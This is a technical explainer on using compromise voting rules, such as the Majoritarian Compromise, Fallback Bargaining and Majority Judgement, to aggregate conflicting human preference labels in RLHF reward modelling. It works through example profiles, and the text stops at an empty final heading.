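# Compromise voting rules for combining conflicting preference labels in reward modelling

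## How conflicting preference labels become one reward

Compromise voting rules choose an option that enough people rank or grade highly enough, rather than the one with the most first-place rankings. They include the Majoritarian Compromise, Fallback Bargaining, the Median Voting Rule and Majority Judgement. Voting theorists developed them for groups choosing among a few options. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they ask many people to judge a model's answers. The people disagree, but the training method needs a single number for each answer. Reward modelling produces this number, and how a developer does it determines whose judgement prevails.

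### From comparisons to a score

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, and at this stage it reproduces the corpus's harmful patterns along with the useful ones. Developers then recruit annotators, who read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. If annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any response, including those no annotator has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

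Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training searches for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. In practice it minimises a loss that adds up, over all labelled pairs with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻,

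log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

With a score gap of 2, a correctly ordered pair adds 0.13 to the total, and a wrongly ordered pair adds 2.13.

These formulas don't record who gave each label. Suppose that three people in five prefer one response and two prefer the other. All five might share the same preference but find the responses close and sometimes make mistakes, or they might form two groups with firm, opposing views. The loss is the same in both cases, and so is the small gap between the fitted scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their main example is the annotator's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather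 not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Even if every customer labels carefully, the fitted reward favours answers that omit the grant, because each comparison counts as a vote and high-income customers cast more of them. Students who depend on the grant then lose that information.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw the general conclusion that once annotators really disagree, fitting one reward is preference aggregation, and we can ask the same questions about it as about any voting rule.

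### Which vote it is

In voting theory, a profile is the full collection of the annotators' rankings for one set of responses. A scoring rule gives fixed points for each rank and selects the response with the highest total. The Borda count is the scoring rule whose points fall by equal steps from first rank to last, so with three responses it gives 2, 1 and 0. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparisons. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each annotator's own ranking is consistent.

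A user asks whether to pay off a mortgage early, and five annotators rank three possible responses: a direct recommendation, a hedged recommendation, and a referral to an adviser with no recommendation. Three annotators rank them direct, hedged, referral, and two rank them hedged, referral, direct. The direct response beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count selects the hedged one. The last column below gives the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for these rankings when every pair comes up equally often, with the direct response set at zero.

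| Response | Ranked 1st / 2nd / 3rd by | Borda points | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 / 0 / 2 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Hedged | 2 / 3 / 0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Referral | 0 / 2 / 3 | 2 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The fitted scores rank the responses in Borda order. They give a probability of 0.58 that an annotator prefers the hedged response to the direct one, although only two of the five annotators do.

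The mismatch arises because all the responses share one scale. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains that for a single pair, the best Bradley–Terry gap always has the sign of the majority. With three responses, the gaps have to add up. All five annotators prefer hedged to referral, so the fit needs a large gap between those two. If direct also scored above hedged, its gap over referral would be larger still, yet two of the five annotators prefer referral to direct. The fit therefore departs from the majority on direct versus hedged, where the vote is close and doing so adds least to the loss.

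Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace its core identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. It follows that the win rate the fitted scores imply for a response, averaged over the opponents it meets, equals its actual average win rate. The actual average win rate is the Borda score, up to a change of scale, and the implied one strictly increases with the fitted score. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

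The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a score for each response that can be set independently, and a training loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure the last condition by adding a small penalty on large scores. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are drawn from a known distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution over responses, but the Borda score then becomes the chance of beating a response drawn from that distribution, which can change which response wins. In the mortgage example, if the direct and hedged responses are sampled equally often, the hedged response comes first only while the referral makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below that share, the direct response overtakes it, even though no annotator has changed a ranking.

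More data does not remove this dependence on how often each response is sampled. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show the same dependence for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their constructed cases, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards for political groups from a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the possible answers changed which answer came first. Language models make the problem worse because sampling one tends to yield many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another opponent.

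The other conditions fail in practice too. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees a few responses from an unlimited supply, few annotators see any given response, and the outcome has to be a score for text that nobody has judged. A real reward model therefore scores everything through shared parameters, so raising one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features and proved that Bradley–Terry fitting fails basic axioms there, including unanimity. Even if every annotator prefers response A to response B, the fitted model can score B higher, which the Borda count would never do. Many developers also reduce each pair to its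 majority label before fitting, which introduces another voting rule. The Borda result is best read as describing the target of the standard loss, and a given reward model may be some way from that target.

Training a model on the reward can amplify the preference that won the vote. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. At β = 10, the gap of 0.31 between the hedged and direct responses multiplies the odds between them by about 21, so a three-to-two disagreement produces a model that almost always hedges.

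### Why annotators disagree

Whether that outcome is a fault depends on why the two outvoted annotators disagreed. They may have made a mistake or read the task differently, or they may want something different from an AI system.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two datasets of real labels. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, they disagreed on 39% of pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators on each of about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Underspecified prompts, where both responses followed reasonable interpretations, played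 a part in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the samples had at most a hundred pairs per dataset at a time and the sorters agreed with one another only moderately. It seems safer to conclude that careless labelling explains a minority of the disagreements. Reward models trained on these data nonetheless favoured one response about as firmly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

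Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take a more sceptical view of conflicting labels in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels arise in this way, especially on value-laden questions, and that developers should identify them before choosing an aggregation method. Using two datasets of human ratings, they report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdict depends on which annotators are included, but it does not by itself show that the removed annotators had no preference, since a person can waver between considerations that all matter to them.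 Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such labels carry partial information, and that many comparisons, where one response is plainly better, rest on stable preferences.

Different readings of the task are harder to catch. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both apply their reading every time, a consistency check will flag neither. Their disagreement looks like a conflict of values, but clearer instructions might resolve it. Causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of annotator disagreement in language processing, notes that an ambiguous text can lead people from different groups to systematically different interpretations. A voting rule receives only the rankings, so it cannot distinguish considered views from mistakes or random clicks, and there is no good reason to compromise between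 them.

### What the labels are for

Knowing exactly why annotators disagree would not settle how much weight a dissenter should have. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on the role developers give their annotators, and distinguishes extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT work as aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant for the labelling work. On this view, a dissenting label is a failed attempt to apply the designers' judgement, so the designers may overrule it, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to filter out noise.

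When annotators' labels are treated as evidence, the designers use them to answer a question. If the question is factual, such as whether a response contains a false statement, several independent judges tend to outperform one, and a majority verdict is again defensible. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the designers need to know how opinion divides. A label that records only the majority side omits that information, and high agreement among annotators is no longer a sign of quality.

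On the authority view, annotators resemble a small legislature. Their labels bind the designers because the annotators are a random or representative sample of the people affected, and the labels need not be correct by any outside standard. How to treat dissent is then a question of fairness. Coyne takes majority rule as the default, partly because people who lose on one issue can win on the next, but he allows that a minority with very different preferences may warrant extra weight.

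Coyne finds that real projects mix these roles, sometimes incoherently. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the company cannot also claim that the remaining annotators speak for the public. Instructions add to the confusion when they tell annotators to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal conviction, because different annotators will choose differently.

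Coyne does not discuss compromise rules, but his distinction shows where they are useful. They add little under extension, where the designers' own view determines the outcome. They also suit factual questions badly, because a response is not more likely to be true just because everyone ranks it second. They fit best where annotators speak for themselves or for a public, and where a bare majority seems too weak a basis for the behaviour of a system that everyone will use.

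The Borda count already tends to favour compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as the response that no subgroup strongly objects to, which fits the hedged answer in the mortgage example, but the Borda count does not guarantee such a winner. Among three responses, one that nine annotators in ten rank first and the tenth ranks last still wins. The rule sets no threshold for how much support is enough. It adds up points, with each step in rank worth the same amount. This fixes the trade-off between ranks in advance, but the sampling of responses then distorts it.

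Compromise rules make that exchange explicit. In the mortgage example, three of the five annotators rank the direct response first, and all five rank the hedged response in their top two. If a developer counts only first places, the direct response wins, which serves the majority fully and the other two annotators worst of all. Counting second places as well gives the hedged response everyone's support, although three of the five like it less than the direct response. Compromise rules differ in how far down the rankings they go to gain wider support, and in what they require before they stop.

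## The compromise rules and how each is computed

Nearly all the compromise rules start by counting each response's support at rank r, which is the number of annotators who place it among their top r responses. At rank 1, this is the number of annotators who rank the response first, and at the last rank, every response has the support of the whole panel. A rule sets a quota, the number of annotators who must support a response, and increases r one rank at a time until at least one response meets the quota.

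In the mortgage example, the rule selects the direct response at rank 1 with a quota of three, and the hedged response at rank 2 with a quota of four. A majority quota therefore produces no compromise when a majority shares a first choice. It can select a response other than the one with the most first places only when there is no such majority.

Voting theorists defined the rules below for elections and negotiations, but the definitions also apply to preference labels if we treat annotators as voters and responses as candidates.

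### One profile for every rule

*Compromise Rules Revisited* (Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver, 2018) groups the rules into one family and constructs a profile on which they disagree. In a reward modelling version of this profile, 100 annotators rank six responses, a to f, to a single prompt. Because the profile was built to make the rules disagree, it shows how they differ but not how often they would. The table gives each response's support at ranks 1 to 5, with the highest number in each column in bold. It leaves out rank 6, where every response has the support of all 100 annotators.

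| Response | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | **19** | 34 | 49 | 66 | 69 | 237 |
| b | 17 | **36** | 49 | 64 | 79 | 245 |
| c | 18 | 35 | 52 | 68 | 90 | **263** |
| d | 16 | 34 | **53** | 67 | 80 | 250 |
| e | 15 | 30 | 48 | **69** | 82 | 244 |
| f | 15 | 31 | 49 | 66 | **100** | 261 |

The Borda points are the sum of a response's support at these five ranks. An annotator's first choice counts in all five, a second choice in four and a last choice in none, which gives the usual 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. (Merlin and colleagues print 246 for b, but its row adds up to 245. The Borda winner is c either way.)

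Response c is also the Condorcet winner. It beats d by 58 annotators to 42, e by 52 to 48, and each of a, b and f by 51 to 49. Yet c has only the second-most support at every rank before the last, trailing by one annotator at each of the first four ranks and by ten at rank 5.

Selecting the response that leads column r is the same as using an elementary scoring rule, which gives one point to each of an annotator's r best responses and none to the rest. The best known of these rules is plurality voting, which uses the first column. It selects a, which 19 annotators rank first but 31 rank last. Under most compromise rules, the deciding column depends on how quickly support builds up in the submitted rankings, so it isn't fixed in advance.

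### Stopping at a majority

James W. Bucklin suggested the Bucklin method, and a few American states used several versions of it in the first half of the twentieth century. If no candidate had a majority of first choices, officials added second choices, and in some versions third choices, to try to find one. Among the six responses, the largest support is 19 from first choices alone and 36 once second choices are added. Adding third choices takes two responses past the halfway mark, c with 52 and d with 53.

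Later theorists proposed more exact rules. Under one of these, the Median Voting Rule, which Bassett and Persky proposed in 1999, c and d tie. The rule is named for an equivalent calculation, which orders the ranks that annotators give each response from best to worst, takes the middle one, and selects the responses whose middle rank is best. Responses c and d have a median rank of 3, and the other four have a median rank of 4. Polat (2013) explains in *Median Rule and Majoritarian Compromise* that Bassett and Persky wanted a rule that a few unusual voters could not easily sway. An annotator who already ranks a response below its median can move it to last place without changing the median, whereas the same move would lower its Borda score.

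The Majoritarian Compromise, which Murat Sertel introduced in 1986, stops at the same rank and then selects the response with the most support there. It therefore picks d over c, by 53 to 52. *The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable* (Yilmaz and Sertel, 1999) proves that the rule never selects an alternative that a strict majority ranks last.

The choice of d depends on a single annotator's third place, even though 58 of the 100 annotators prefer c to d. Once the count stops at rank 3, the Majoritarian Compromise ignores the lower ranks, where c does better. Ten annotators rank c last, while twenty rank d last. The rule would still select d if all 47 annotators who place d outside their top three ranked it last.

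With an even number of annotators, the quota also depends on whether exactly half counts as a majority. In *Positional voting systems generated by cumulative standings functions*, Llamazares and Peña set the Majoritarian Compromise quota at half the voters when their number is even. Quotas of 50 and 51 give the same result in the 100-annotator profile, but the choice can matter a good deal on a small panel.

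Suppose two of four annotators rank four responses A, B, D, C and the other two rank them C, B, D, A. With a quota of two, the count stops at rank 1 with a tie between A and C, each of which half the annotators rank last. With a quota of three, no response qualifies at rank 1, and B wins at rank 2 with the support of all four annotators.

Polat shows that the Median Voting Rule falls between these two quotas on an even panel, because it averages the two middle ranks. That gives A and C a median of 2.5 and B a median of 2, so B wins here too. Odd panels don't have this ambiguity, and Polat proves that on them the Median Voting Rule and the Majoritarian Compromise select the same responses if both break ties by support.

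### Any quota, up to unanimity

The quota need not be a majority. *Fallback Bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) starts from negotiation, where an agreement normally needs everyone's consent. Each bargainer ranks the possible agreements. They then fall back together, from first choices to second choices and so on, until they reach an alternative that everyone has accepted. Among the six responses, this happens at rank 5, because all 100 annotators have f in their top five.

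Fallback Bargaining picks the response whose worst rank is best, so theorists also call it the maximin rule. Response f wins because it is the only one that nobody ranks last, even though only 15 annotators rank it first and 34 rank it fifth of six.

Requiring unanimity on a large panel means that one annotator can change the outcome. If one of the hundred annotators moved f to last place, no response would have everyone's support until rank 6, where all six would tie. A quota of 99 would still select f.

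Brams and Kilgour allow such quotas in a general version, q-approval fallback bargaining, in which q can be any number from one to the size of the panel. With a quota of 66, no response reaches the quota at rank 3. At rank 4 every response except b does, and e wins because it has the most support, with 69. Merlin and colleagues define the rule with this tie-break. Llamazares and Peña describe it without one, which would leave a, c, d, e and f tied.

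With the tie-break, the whole range of quotas divides as follows.

| Quota | Deciding rank | Selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 1 | a |
| 20 to 36 | 2 | b |
| 37 to 53 | 3 | d |
| 54 to 69 | 4 | e |
| 70 to 100 | 5 | f |

A developer who required 54 supporters rather than 53 would get e instead of d from the same rankings, so the threshold needs to be justified. There are familiar arguments for requiring half or all of the annotators, but it is much harder to say why 66 should be enough and 53 too few.

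Brams and Kilgour also let bargainers mark a point in their rankings below which they would prefer no agreement, so the procedure can end in an impasse. Annotators could likewise mark responses they find unacceptable. The result might then be that none of the sampled responses has enough support, which plain rankings cannot show.

### Stopping early

Condorcet's practical method counts only first and second places. If more than half of the annotators rank the same response first, it wins. Otherwise the winner is the response with the most first and second places combined, even if that total is not a majority. No response in the profile comes near the 51 first places needed to win outright, so the method selects b, which has 36 first and second places combined, one more than c.

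Merlin and colleagues describe all the rules so far with two numbers, a quota q and a rank limit r. The count begins at rank 1 and stops at the first rank where some response has q supporters. If no response has reached the quota by rank r, the response with the most support at that rank wins. Each pair of numbers defines two rules. A (q, r)-compromise declares a tie among all the responses that reach the quota at the stopping rank, while a refined (q, r)-compromise keeps only those with the most support at that rank.

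| Rule | Quota | Rank limit | If several responses reach the quota | Selected from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | None needed | Most support wins | a |
| Condorcet's practical method | Majority | 2 | Most support wins | b |
| Median Voting Rule | Majority | None needed | All tie | c and d |
| Majoritarian Compromise | Majority | None needed | Most support wins | d |
| q-approval fallback bargaining | 66 | None needed | Most support wins | e |
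| Fallback Bargaining | All 100 | None needed | All tie | f |

The tie-break can change which responses win under every rule in the table except Fallback Bargaining, where responses that reach unanimity together have equal support. For example, with a quota of 1 and no tie-break, every response that anyone ranks first would win, which in this profile means all six.

Most of the rules need no rank limit because a simple count guarantees that they will stop. Suppose that n annotators rank m responses. By rank r, the annotators have filled nr places between them. If every response still had fewer than q supporters, the responses could account for at most m(q − 1) of those places. So some response must have reached the quota once nr is larger than m(q − 1), and the first rank at which this is certain is

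r = ⌊m(q − 1) / n⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Merlin and colleagues derive this bound from a theorem of Brams and Kilgour.

With 12 responses, 3 annotators and a quota of 2, the bound is rank 5. The annotators' first four choices could cover all 12 responses without giving any response two supporters, but their fifth choices would have to repeat responses already named. With a quota of 3, the bound would be rank 9.

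When the quota is exactly half of an even panel, the count never has to go below the middle of the rankings, so at least half of the annotators rank the selected response in the upper half. A quota of more than half can require one more rank when the numbers of annotators and responses are both even. For example, with six responses and 100 annotators, the count goes no further than rank 3 for a quota of 50 and rank 4 for a quota of 51.

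Unanimity offers much less protection. With two annotators, the count stops at about the middle of the list, but once there are at least as many annotators as responses, it can reach the last rank. Brams and Kilgour describe the unanimous outcome as "at least middling in everybody's ranking". That description fits two bargainers, but not the 34 annotators who rank f fifth of six.

These rules select winners, while a reward model has to give every response a score. Llamazares and Peña provide formulas that do so. For the Majoritarian Compromise, take a response that first reaches the quota at rank k and has support S there. Its score is

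(m − 1 − k) + S / n.

The bracket gives a higher score to responses that stop at an earlier rank, and the fraction orders the responses that stop at the same rank. In the profile, d scores 2.53, c 2.52, e 1.69, a and f 1.66, and b 1.64. Only the order of these scores is meaningful. The gap between c and e is 83 times the gap between d and c, but the rankings give no evidence that annotators find the first difference 83 times as important. A developer who used the scores directly as rewards would be training on gaps produced by the formula.

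### Efficient compromises

Each supporter gained by going further down the rankings likes the response less than those who ranked it higher. *Efficiency in the degree of compromise* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2004) proposes that going further down should at least increase the number of supporters. A rank is efficient if the largest support at that rank is greater than the largest support at any higher rank. An efficient compromise is a response with the most support at an efficient rank.

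Merlin and colleagues illustrate the idea with six annotators and four responses, which we can call w, x, y and z.

| Response | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| x | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| z | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

At rank 1, w leads with three supporters. At rank 2 all four responses have three, so settling for second choices gains nobody and the rank is inefficient. At rank 3, y has all six, which is a real gain. Rank 4 adds nothing more. The efficient compromises are therefore w and y. (The formula that Merlin and colleagues print would also count ranks 2 and 4 as efficient, because it requires every leading response to have had the same support earlier. Their worked answer requires this of only one.)

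Condorcet's practical method can violate the condition. If a response needs more than half of the first places to win, w falls one short. The method then moves to rank 2 and declares all four responses tied, including x and z, which are not efficient compromises.

In the 100-annotator profile, the largest support rises at every rank from 1 to 5, and the efficient compromises are a, b, d, e and f. These are exactly the responses that at least one quota selects, and Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that the two sets are always the same when support breaks the ties. Choosing a quota therefore means choosing one of the efficient compromises.

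The set leaves out c, although c wins the Borda count and every head-to-head comparison. Of the compromise rules in the table, only the Median Voting Rule selects c, and only in a tie. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver showed that the Borda count, rules that always select a Condorcet winner, and several other standard methods can choose inefficient compromises. That could count against those methods or against the condition. Here, failing the condition seems a weak objection to c, which trails the leader by one annotator at each of the first four ranks, with a different leader each time. The condition compares responses at one rank at a time, so it does not take into account how consistently a response does well across ranks.

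### Majority Judgement

*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) sets out Majority Judgement, which uses grades instead of ranks. Each annotator would grade every response on the same verbal scale, for instance Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject. A response's majority grade is its median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of annotators is even, so more than half of the annotators gave the response at least that grade. The response with the highest majority grade wins.

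Ties are common because a scale has only a few grades. The rule breaks a tie by removing one majority grade from each tied response, recomputing the majority grades from those left, and repeating until they differ.

Merlin and colleagues point out that the method also works on rankings if each rank serves as a grade. It starts with the same tie on the profile as the Median Voting Rule, because c and d both have a majority grade of "third". The table shows each removal.

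| Grades removed from each | Grades left | Position of the majority grade, counting from the best | Grades of "third" or better left for c | Grades of "third" or better left for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 51st | 52 | 53 |
| 1 | 99 | 50th | 51 | 52 |
| 2 | 98 | 50th | 50 | 51 |
| 3 | 97 | 49th | 49 | 50 |
| 4 | 96 | 49th | 48 | 49 |

After four removals, c has only 48 grades of "third" or better, so its 49th-best grade is "fourth". The 49th-best grade for d is still "third", so d wins.

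The Majoritarian Compromise also selects d. Polat describes the two tie-breaks as no different from each other, but although they agree on this profile, they can differ on others. Suppose seven annotators rank responses X, Y and Z. Three rank them X, Y, Z, one ranks them Y, X, Z, one ranks them Z, X, Y, and two rank them Z, Y, X. X and Y both have a median rank of 2. Six annotators rank Y first or second, and five rank X first or second, so the Majoritarian Compromise selects Y.

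Under Majority Judgement, two removals take away both of X's second places, leaving three first places and two last places, so X's median becomes first. Y's median is still second, so X wins. The Majoritarian Compromise in effect counts only the annotators who rank a tied response below the median. X has two of these and Y has one, which favours Y. Majority Judgement also takes account of the annotators who rank a response above the median. X has three of these and Y has one, which is why X wins although more annotators rank it last.

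Using ranks as grades makes the comparison possible, but it removes what Balinski and Laraki consider the point of Majority Judgement. In *Judge: Don't Vote!* they argue that the traditional model of social choice theory is poor and present Majority Judgement as the product of a more realistic one. An annotator who ranks six responses has to use each rank exactly once, so one response must come last even if all six are excellent. With grades, the annotator can call all six Excellent or reject them all. Adding a new response can also push another from third to fourth place, but it doesn't have to change that response's grade.

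Grades also describe the winner in absolute terms. An independent online primary for the French presidential election used the method in December 2016. Merlin and colleagues report that 50.64% of its 32,685 participants graded the winner, Charlotte Marchandise, "very good". A ranking could have shown only that they preferred her to the other candidates. This information is useful only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by each grade, and whether they do is one of the main disputes about the method.

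Grades can also reverse a result without any annotator changing which response they prefer. In the mortgage example, the direct response wins if ranks serve as grades, because three of the five annotators rank it first. Suppose those three grade both the direct and the hedged responses Good, because their preference is too slight to show on the scale. The other two grade the hedged response Very good and the direct response Poor. Both responses then have a majority grade of Good, and the tie is broken by removing one Good from each. This leaves the direct response with two Goods and two Poors, so its majority grade drops to Poor. The hedged response's majority grade stays at Good, so it wins. If the three had graded the direct response one step higher, at Very good, it would have won without a tie-break.

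## What labels the rules need and where they enter training

Most preference data consist of choices between two responses, and with only two responses the compromise rules reduce to majority, supermajority or unanimity votes. The Majoritarian Compromise, the Median Voting Rule and Majority Judgement with ranks as grades give the same result as a majority vote. If three of five annotators prefer X to Y, X has a majority at rank 1 and the count stops. If the panel splits evenly, all three rules declare a tie. Fallback Bargaining selects X only if all five annotators rank it first. Otherwise the count moves to rank 2, where both responses have everyone's support, and the rule declares a tie. Quotas between a majority and unanimity work like supermajority votes, so a quota of four produces a winner from a 4–1 split but not from a 3–2 split.

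The rules need rankings of at least three responses, because with only two, the second-place response is also the last. Rules that use grades can find a compromise between two responses. Suppose one annotator grades X Excellent and Y Very good, another grades X Poor and Y Reject, and a third grades X Poor and Y Very good. Two of the three prefer X, but Majority Judgement selects Y because Y's median grade is Very good and X's is Poor.

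### What pair labels can recover

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this procedure implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by average win rate, and after a majority vote every pair has a win rate of one or zero, so the average simply counts contests won. In the mortgage example, the direct response wins two contests, the hedged response one and the referral none. The reward model would now put the direct response first, although the original labels put the hedged one first. The five-to-nothing vote for hedged over referral has become the same kind of label as the three-to-two vote for direct over hedged. (A response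 that wins every contest has no finite best score, so the fit again needs a small penalty on large scores.)

Xiao and colleagues point out that most comparisons receive only one label, because a second would double the cost. With only one label per comparison, ordinary training already gives the Copeland order, but each "majority" is one person's opinion.

The Copeland rule, which is not a compromise rule, selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the 100-annotator profile it therefore picks c, whereas the Majoritarian Compromise picks d. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the rule often produces a tie when there is no Condorcet winner. Its main advantage is that it needs little information. Ge and colleagues, who propose a variant, explain that a developer needs to know only which response wins each contest and which preferences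 are unanimous, and can estimate both by sampling.

Compromise rules need more than this, and even exact vote totals for every pair of responses are not enough. A construction in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) gives a small example. One panel of two annotators ranks three responses A > B > C and C > B > A, and another panel of two ranks them B > A > C and C > A > B. Both panels split one to one on every comparison, so a method that uses only pair totals has to treat them alike. With a quota of two, however, B wins on the first panel and A wins on the second.

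Showing annotators longer lists doesn't fully solve the problem. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz showed, in effect, that if each annotator ranks only t of the m responses, a developer can compute exactly those scoring rules whose points follow a polynomial of degree less than t in the rank. With pairs, the points must fall on a straight line, as they do in the Borda count. The points of an elementary scoring rule drop in a single step, and a polynomial needs degree m − 1 to fit that step over m ranks. So in general, a developer can't recover the support at any rank above the last unless annotators rank all m responses together.

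This is a worst-case result, and many real profiles will be easier. It also assumes that the developer can't link one annotator's answers to different questions. If an annotator labels all ten pairs among five responses and the labels don't contradict each other, they determine a complete ranking. Developers who want to keep the option of using a compromise rule should therefore record who gave each label.

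They also need enough annotators if the panel is meant to represent a larger population. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives a sample size for the Bucklin method. Suppose that at least a share ε of the population would have to change their votes to change the winner. A random sample of

(9 / 2ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

complete rankings is then enough to find the population's winner with probability at least 1 − δ. For five responses, a margin of 10% and a 5% risk of error, that is about 2,400 rankings for a single prompt. Fewer may do, since the formula gives a number that is always sufficient, but a panel of three to five people is a very weak guide to what a population would choose.

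### Voting on the labels for each prompt

A developer can apply a compromise rule at three points, the first of which is before training, on the labels themselves. Several annotators rank the same responses to a prompt. The developer counts each response's support at each rank, uses the counts to order the responses, and trains the reward model on that order instead of the raw labels. The order splits into pairs, so the training method can stay the same.

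Some developers already collect ranked lists of the right length. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its 2022 InstructGPT work, in which annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. But usually one person ranks each list, rather than a panel, so every compromise rule returns that person's first choice.

If some annotators rank only part of the list, the developer can consider every full ranking consistent with each partial one, as *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) does. For example, an annotator who has seen three of five responses and ranked X first might place X first, second or third on the full list. If the same response wins whichever full rankings are used, the developer doesn't need the missing labels. Otherwise, the developer has to collect more labels or predict them.

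*RewardAnything* (2025) uses a related method to merge rankings from several language models acting as judges. Its algorithm looks for the longest sequence of responses that at least K judges put in the same order. K is a kind of quota, but a compromise rule's quota is the number of annotators who must rank a particular response highly enough, even if they disagree about everything else.

### Voting with a reward model for each annotator

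The second option is to fit a separate reward model for each annotator and combine the models' outputs by vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes such a system. It learns a small set of reward functions shared by all annotators, and a set of weights for each annotator. An annotator's predicted reward for a response is the weighted sum of the shared functions' scores. Training fits the functions and weights together, using pair labels that record who gave them. Adding an annotator then requires estimating only a few weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough.

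When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses. The reward models of a selected jury each rank all the candidates, and a voting rule picks the response that the user sees. Freedman tried instant-runoff voting, the Copeland rule, the Borda count and plurality. He did not try any of the four compromise rules, but the system accepts any rule that takes rankings. A developer could also use the jury's ranking as training data for a single reward model.

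Because complete rankings are scarce, this approach predicts them from ordinary pair labels. It needs only a few labels from each annotator, and the annotators never have to see the candidates.

The predictions can be wrong, and a compromise rule hides how uncertain they are. It counts a second place the same whether the reward model scored the response well above the next one or almost level with it. With a quota of four on a five-person jury, one wrong prediction can change the winner. The errors may also have a common source, because all the jurors use the same underlying functions. If those functions miss something that a few annotators care about, no choice of weights can recover it.

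A developer with too few labels per person could fit one model for each group of annotators. Each group would then count once toward the quota, so a group of ten people would have as much influence as a group of a thousand unless the developer weighted the votes. Each group's model would still combine its members' labels with the usual Bradley–Terry method, so any compromise would be between groups and not within them.

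### Voting on whole policies

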